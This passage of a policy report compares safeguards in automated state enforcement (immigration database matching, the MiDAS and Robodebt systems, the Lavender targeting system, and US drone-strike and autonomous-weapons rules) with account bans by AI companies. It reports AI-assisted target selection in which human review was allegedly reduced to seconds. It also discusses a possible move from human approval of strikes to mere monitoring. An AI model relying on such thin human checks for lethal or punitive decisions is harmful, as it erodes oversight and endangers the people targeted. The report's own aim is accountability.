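Recent US immigration enforcement relies on data matching and, increasingly, on AI. The best-documented case used an ordinary database search. In spring 2025, officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI database and got roughly 6,400 matches. The database lists people whom police arrested or charged, including many whose cases prosecutors later dropped.

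Akshar Patel, a student in Texas whose reckless-driving charge had been dropped, was on a spreadsheet of 734 students. The Associated Press reported that an official who received the spreadsheet replied within 24 hours, instructing that all their records be ended in SEVIS, the government's register of foreign students. One person working the full 24 hours would have had about two minutes for each student. At a court hearing, Judge Ana Reyes said the speed suggested that nobody had reviewed the cases individually.

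The government said that ending a SEVIS record did not end a student's legal status. Universities and students had understood that it did, and some students stopped attending classes or left the country. After dozens of judges issued temporary orders against it, the government said in late April that it would restore the records. Checking how each charge had ended would have cleared Patel before anyone changed his record. A company that bans people because of old flags can likewise check how each flag was resolved.

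In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas and other designated terrorist groups. Officials defended this as a sensible use of available technology to protect national security. The department hasn't published the tool's error rate or the threshold for sending a case to a human reviewer.

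Evidence at a trial in Boston that July showed that analysts at the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had drawn names largely from a private website that lists critics of Israel. The analysts wrote reports for the State Department, whose officials decided on the visas. In September the judge, William Young, ruled that the government had unlawfully targeted non-citizens for political speech. The government denied having such a policy. The process included several human reviewers, but they couldn't protect people who were under review because of their lawful speech.

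Notice and appeal were also weak. The State Department didn't tell Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student who had co-written a student newspaper article about Gaza, that it had revoked her visa. She found out when masked officers arrested her in the street. American courts can review a visa revocation only in narrow circumstances, mainly when it is the sole ground for deportation. A notice that named the article would have let her respond before she spent six weeks in detention. A company has even less excuse for omitting such a notice, because closing an account doesn't depend on surprise.

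ICE and border officers also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government images for a match. The Department of Homeland Security says the app is lawful, uses a deliberately high matching threshold, and searches only limited immigration records. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the department, said ICE had told his staff that officers could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate. In an Oregon case reported by 404 Media, officers scanned a woman twice and got two different names.

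The human check is therefore the officer holding the phone, who has often already stopped the person. The government keeps the photos as a record for 15 years, even those of citizens, according to a document obtained by 404 Media, but the person stopped cannot appeal on the spot. In the department's public list of AI systems from January 2026, ICE described its monitoring of the app as still in progress, although officers had been using it since the previous spring, according to WIRED.

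The simplest safeguard would be to let a credible identity document outweigh a match until someone has checked the document. AI developers that ask customers for selfie scans could adopt the same rule. A customer who fails the scan but has a valid passport should get a human check rather than a ban.

Other tools help choose whom officers look for. ELITE, a program the software company Palantir made for ICE, shows possible targets on a map and scores each address by how likely the person is to live there, according to 404 Media. Armed officers who act on an address with a low score could go to another family's home, so someone should confirm the address before a raid.

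Britain's Home Office uses a tool that recommends actions in immigration cases, and it says that a person remains responsible for every decision. Documents obtained in 2024 by Privacy International, a campaign group, show that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. This gave officials an incentive to agree with the tool, which any company could immediately address in its own system by requiring a one-sentence reason for either choice.

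### What courts can order

A government can do much more to people than a company can, including seizing their wages, freezing their assets and locking them up. Pike can take her work to another developer, although an accusation of building malware may follow her. Because the state's penalties are more severe, some of its safeguards would be excessive for a ban on a week-old account.

It is also easier to make the state answer publicly for its actions. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency took Grant Bauserman's tax refund in June 2015, six months after demanding $19,910 from him for fraud, although he had protested in time. It later declared its findings void and returned the money. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people in his position could sue the state for damages. The case ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people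 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency had separately promised more than $20.8 million in refunds after its review.

In June 2026 Australia's Federal Court approved A$475 million for people harmed by Robodebt, on top of refunds and an earlier settlement that paid about A$112 million. Services Australia expects the first fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). People who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

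Pausing collection during disputes would have prevented much of this damage. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials generally stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it. That rule would also have protected Bauserman's refund. A company could do the equivalent by restoring limited access when it fails to decide an appeal by the deadline, as proposed earlier.

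Courts are less willing to hold individual officials responsible. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (Sutton, 2023), another MiDAS case, a federal appeals court held that two supervisors at Michigan's agency were not liable to the last four claimants because the procedures those claimants faced had not violated clearly established law. A company's managers are unlikely to face any personal claim over a ban.

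Users of AI services usually have weaker legal claims than Bauserman did, since constitutional rights to a fair procedure don't bind private companies. Some terms of service also require private arbitration, where a single user has little chance of obtaining internal records. A developer could narrow this gap by promising paying customers, in its contract, the evidence against them, an outside review and a refund for a wrongful ban. A court or arbitrator could then enforce those promises.

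## How states authorise and review lethal targeting

A court cannot undo a mistaken killing as it can order a state to refund a seized tax payment. Checks on lethal force therefore have to work before the attack, because a later review can protect only people targeted afterwards. Some states have written such checks down, and Israel's Supreme Court has ruled on them in detail.

### When the law allows an attack on a known person

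Outside war, human rights law lets the police kill someone only when strictly necessary to protect life from an immediate threat. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers at almost any time, even while they sleep, unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. They may attack civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

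These rules are hard to apply to armed groups without uniforms. If a man fires rockets on Monday and Friday and repairs cars in between, it is unclear whether an army may attack him on Wednesday.

In Public Committee Against Torture v. Government (2006), Israel's Supreme Court considered a human rights organisation's request to stop the army's targeted killings in the West Bank and Gaza. According to figures in the judgment, these operations had killed close to 300 members of armed groups and about 150 civilians near them by the end of 2005.

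The Court held that someone who joins an armed group and attacks repeatedly loses protection for the whole period, including the days of rest. Someone who took part once and then left the group gets it back. The Court declined to ban targeted killing or to approve it in general, and set four conditions for each attack on a civilian who has lost protection:

1. The army needs well-verified information about who the person is and what he has done. The burden of proof is on the army, and it is a heavy one.
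2. The army may not attack if a less harmful means would do, such as arrest and trial. It need not try an arrest that would put soldiers' lives at too great a risk.
3. Afterwards, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person and how the attack went. Innocent victims may be owed compensation.
4. The expected harm to other civilians must be proportionate.

Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, illustrated the last condition with the example of a sniper shooting from his porch. Soldiers may fire back even if they might hit a neighbour, but they may not bomb the building from the air if that would harm scores of residents.

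The judgment leaves the decision before an attack entirely to the army and the security services, so much depends on the investigation afterwards. In July 2002 the Israeli air force killed Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, by dropping a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza City. The bomb also killed more than a dozen civilians, many of them children. A special commission reported on the attack in February 2011, almost nine years later. It blamed faulty intelligence about who was in the buildings and found no grounds for criminal charges. Its independence is doubtful, because its members included a retired general and a former security service official.

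### The American approval process

In May 2013 President Obama issued the Presidential Policy Guidance, a set of rules for strikes on suspected terrorists outside the United States and "areas of active hostilities". It covered countries such as Yemen and Somalia, but not Afghanistan. The government released a redacted version in 2016 after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it. A strike on a named person went through these steps:

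1. The agency that would carry out the strike nominated the person and supplied a profile with the intelligence against him. He had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans.
2. The agency's own lawyers reviewed the nomination, and then lawyers at the National Security Council did.
3. Senior officials from several departments considered whether he met the standard and whether anyone could capture him instead.
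4. If they all agreed, the head of the agency could approve the nomination after notifying the president. If they disagreed, or if the target was an American, the president decided.
5. Before firing, the operators needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill civilians.

Officials had to review the approved names every year. After a strike, the agency had 48 hours to report in writing what it had done, on what basis, and whom it had killed.

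The guidance separated approval of the name from approval of the strike, so a man could be on the list for months while operators waited for him to be away from his family. But the "near certainty" standard had no numerical threshold, and operators could meet it and still be wrong. In January 2015, a strike near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed two aid workers, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Nobody watching the compound had known that al-Qaeda was holding them hostage there.

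The government also published no error rate that outsiders could check. In 2016 it estimated that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015, many of them before the guidance, had killed 64 to 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which counted from news reports and local sources, estimated 380 to 801.

Later presidents changed the rules, mostly in secret. In 2017 President Trump replaced the guidance with rules that dropped the "continuing, imminent threat" requirement and let commanders approve strikes under broad plans for each country. President Biden suspended those rules in 2021. In October 2022 he issued a memorandum that again generally required the president to approve each name. It also required near certainty that the target was correctly identified and that no civilians would be harmed. In February 2025 CBS News reported that the second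 Trump administration had eased these limits and widened the range of people commanders could attack. The new text is not public, so people outside the government cannot know exactly what an American commander must now establish before killing a named person.

Recent practice suggests that states no longer always check a target's identity before a strike. Between September and December 2025, American forces killed more than 100 people in attacks on boats that they said were carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, said after a briefing that officials did not think they had to identify the people on board. The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, but many legal scholars dispute this.

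### Intelligence, law and the authority to strike

American targeting doctrine, the military's official procedure for choosing what to attack, divides the work before a planned strike into separate steps. The latest public version dates from 2018.

| Step | Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Is the intelligence about this target accurate? | Intelligence analysts, including some from outside the command |
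| Validation | Would an attack serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement? | The commander's staff, with a military lawyer |
| Authority to strike | Is this attack, with this weapon at this time, worth the expected harm? | A commander whose rank depends partly on that harm |

A legal check can't correct a mistaken identification, because the lawyer starts from the facts in the file. In August 2021, days after a bombing at Kabul airport, American analysts followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours and mistook its driver's errands for preparations for another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. An Air Force inquiry found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. Its recommendations included a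 "red team" in the strike cell to argue that the target might be innocent.

Analysts estimate how many civilians an attack is likely to kill, based on the weapon, the building and who is usually there at that hour. This estimate determines how senior the approver must be. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved them all.

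That 100% approval rate has two possible explanations, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which is right. Commanders may have dropped their weaker proposals because they knew that Rumsfeld would see them, in which case the rule worked even though he refused nothing. Or he may have approved whatever he was sent.

### The case for due process after a strike

*Due Process and Targeted Killing of Terrorists* (2009), by the law professors Richard Murphy and Afsheen John Radsan, a former CIA lawyer, applies the constitutional right to a fair procedure to the CIA's drone strikes. It starts from two Supreme Court cases, *Hamdi* and *Boumediene*, which gave detained terrorism suspects a chance to challenge their detention. In *Hamdi*, the Court used the three-factor test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

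It would be odd if the state owed some process to a prisoner before it kept him locked up, but none to a man it kills. His life is at stake, and there is a real risk of error. But the due process test also weighs the burden on the government, which rules out a hearing beforehand because a man who received notice of a strike would leave. Murphy and Radsan therefore propose that people independent of the operation, though still within the executive branch, investigate every targeted killing afterwards and publish as much as security allows. In a 2011 article they added that the CIA should normally be sure beyond reasonable doubt that its target is a fighter.

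Justice Thomas had already raised the main objection in his Hamdi dissent, where he warned that the majority's reasoning could require notice and a hearing before the military bombed anyone, which he considered absurd. Murphy and Radsan answer that the timing of due process is flexible. This addresses his example but not his broader view that judges should not supervise a war.

The constitution may not protect most of the targets either, because they are foreigners abroad. Americans have had little more success in court. In 2010 a judge dismissed a case that Nasser al-Aulaqi had brought to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American preacher who had joined al-Qaeda in Yemen. A drone strike killed Anwar in 2011. In 2014 another judge accepted that Anwar's right to due process was at stake, but held that his family could not sue the officials responsible.

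A lawsuit by Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria who believed his own government was trying to kill him, got slightly further. A judge let his claim proceed in 2018 but dismissed it in 2019 because the evidence was a state secret. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that he hadn't plausibly shown the United States was behind the attacks he had survived. Kareem could not find out whether he was on a target list, whereas people on the No Fly List eventually got at least some reasons from the government.

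Other critics think Murphy and Radsan ask for too little, because the investigators would work for the same president who ordered the strike, and the person killed is the one most likely to have spotted a mistake. The military's internal reviews support this complaint. In 2021 the New York Times obtained more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. Investigators had almost never visited the site or spoken to survivors, and no released record included a finding of wrongdoing. Reviewing every strike would still be better than reviewing only those that reach a newspaper, provided that investigators interview witnesses.

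### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published allegations from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers claimed that Lavender scored most of Gaza's population by how likely each person was to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

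The sources said that the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The sources also claimed that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

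The Israeli military denies most of this. In statements quoted on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and described the magazine's figures as "baseless in fact". It said its systems help human analysts and don't replace them, and that analysts must independently confirm that each target is lawful.

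If the allegations are right, the army sampled its system's output, as a careful company should, but treated a 10% error rate as a reason to check less. At that rate, the system would have wrongly identified 3,700 of 37,000 people. The sample also tested only whether someone belonged to an armed group, which does not settle whether the law allowed an attack on him. A list adopted this way would not meet the Israeli Supreme Court's requirement for well-verified information about each person.

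Lack of staff would be a poor excuse for such short reviews. Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. If two analysts had each spent an hour on every file, the work would have taken 74,000 hours, or about a month for 460 people. The army had just called up some 300,000 reservists. Few of them could have assessed Arabic intelligence files, but the army could have attacked fewer people while it found enough qualified analysts.

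Later reporting supports parts of the account but does not confirm Lavender's error rate. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said they still complied with the law.

In February 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the only evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which listed at least 1,000 school students taking an exam. He caught the mistake by opening the spreadsheet, a check that would almost certainly have taken more than 20 seconds.

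In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli military database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The military disputed the figures. They can't be used to measure Lavender's accuracy, because the database leaves out fighters the army couldn't name and doesn't show how anyone became a target.

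### American rules in 2026

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, from 2012. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* sets out its categories. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Both must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard with no agreed definition. The last revision, in January 2023, added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

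Even the category with more human control has unclear limits. Suppose a commander sends drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Just Security points out that the directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks nearby. A company would face the same difficulty if a manager approved a ban on "this network of forty accounts" and software kept adding accounts to the network.

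The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon appears not to have publicly announced a new version by early December. It has moved faster on the weapons themselves. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

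Under the directive, weapons that choose their own targets can be lawful if they pass a senior review or fall into an exempt category, such as certain defences against incoming missiles. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claims that under the directive a human has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This overstates what the directive requires, though it may describe what the military does.

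The directive also concentrates on weapons, although much of the military's use of AI now comes earlier, when planners decide what to attack. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. But NOTUS reported that Claude helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, or one every 86 seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would bring AI planning tools under the directive's rules.

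In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg saw the document and quoted a new chapter on the future in a report carried by NDTV. The chapter says a human initiates actions in current systems, and it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use.

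The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This response describes the present, while the claim it answered describes a possible future, so both can be true. But moving from approving attacks to monitoring them would change what happens when nobody acts. Suppose a system proposes three attacks a minute and the officer in charge spends two minutes on the telephone. The six attacks proposed in that time would wait if each needed her approval, but would go ahead if she were only monitoring. The authorisation table proposed earlier for all kinds of enforcement treats silence as a refusal for lethal force, where that rule matters most.

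The Pentagon doesn't consistently follow the softer guidance it already has. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system in use (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

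Congress may turn some of these policies into law. The Senate committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require a way for people to intervene or stop an attack, records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and a central register of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon but goes further in one respect, by extending the directive to AI that develops targets or recommends attacks (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

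The Senate text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from two Democratic senators. Under that bill, officials would review a weapon before development and again before its first use, each time with a legal review, and their verification would expire after three years. However, an official could waive the updated legal review for a weapon going into a real conflict. The bill would also exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defence secretary judged it safer than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days.

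In mid-November Congress still had to agree on a final text and pass it, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

During the war in Iran, an American strike hit a primary school beside a naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. NOTUS writes that the military had labelled the school as a military facility because of "reportedly outdated data". Without published findings from the investigation, that explanation is unconfirmed, and it would be wrong to conclude that AI chose the school or that a human reviewer overlooked it.

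### Which parts a company could borrow

The table compares the more careful military procedures described above with their closest equivalents in account enforcement.

| Part | Lethal targeting | Account enforcement | Worth copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Analysts vet the intelligence about the target | Someone checks who was using the account | Yes |
| Legality | A lawyer checks the attack separately | A different person checks whether the rule covers the conduct | Yes |
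| Approval | More senior as expected civilian deaths rise | More senior as more people stand to lose access | Yes |
| Expiry | A yearly review of names under the 2013 guidance | An end date for each measure and a retest of each rule | Yes, with shorter periods |
| Record | Secret, if it exists | A case file that the user can partly read | Only the duty to keep one |
| Notice and appeal | None | Reasons and a fresh review | No; companies must do better |
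| Later review | Internal, usually after a complaint or press report | A random sample as well as appeals | Yes, in the mandatory form that Murphy and Radsan propose |
| Time to decide | Sometimes seconds | A day or more, once a pause is in place | No |

Separate checks of identity and legality would help in a case like Joanna Pike's. One analyst would establish whether she or a colleague had used the login, and another would consider whether the malware rule covers work that a client has authorised. An analyst who does both may see a vivid log of someone rebuilding ransomware and treat the question of who typed it as settled. The Air Force's red team idea is also easy to copy, by asking one person to write the best innocent explanation before anybody approves a ban.

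Military lawyers and officers have suggested similar steps for AI-recommended strikes. The Cove article describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to approve an attack recommended by an ally's AI. It proposes a second approver above a set level of risk, a review afterwards that names the model and its confidence score, and a short script for the legal officer. The first question in the script is whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". A reviewer of bans could start with the same question to identify files that contain only automated flags.

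To scale approval to harm, a company first has to count the people who would lose access. For Belo, the money-transfer company, that was more than 60 staff and possibly its customers. A company could then require a more senior approver for each tenfold increase in that number. The strikes Rumsfeld approved in Iraq suggest that seniority alone may change nothing, so the senior approver should also get planted test cases.

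Much of the military procedure exists because an army can't warn its target, give him its evidence or hear his side, since he would escape or shoot back. A company can easily do all three after pausing an account, so it can rarely cite secrecy or urgency as a reason not to. Only referrals to the police over an imminent attack come close to the military's time pressure, and in those cases the company asks the police to investigate instead of using force itself.

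Some people will object that comparing automated enforcement with lethal targeting makes weak safeguards look respectable. Military procedures sound rigorous, with their vetting, validation and near certainty, but they have allowed strikes that killed civilians in Kabul and Gaza. Critics of the 2006 Israeli judgment on targeted killing complain that it gave the practice a legal form while the army went on choosing its targets in secret. A company might likewise advertise "military-grade review" of its bans and point to its many stages of approval. There is also something grotesque about comparing the closure of an account with the killing of a child.

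The objection is a good reason to copy individual safeguards rather than whole systems, and only where there is some reason to think they work. The case for separating the identity check from the legal one comes largely from strikes that went wrong. The objection would be stronger if companies had better examples to follow than the military, but many currently have no second approver at all. A company that borrows these steps should publish how many planted mistakes its approvers catch. Neither the American nor the Israeli military has released that figure for its strikes.
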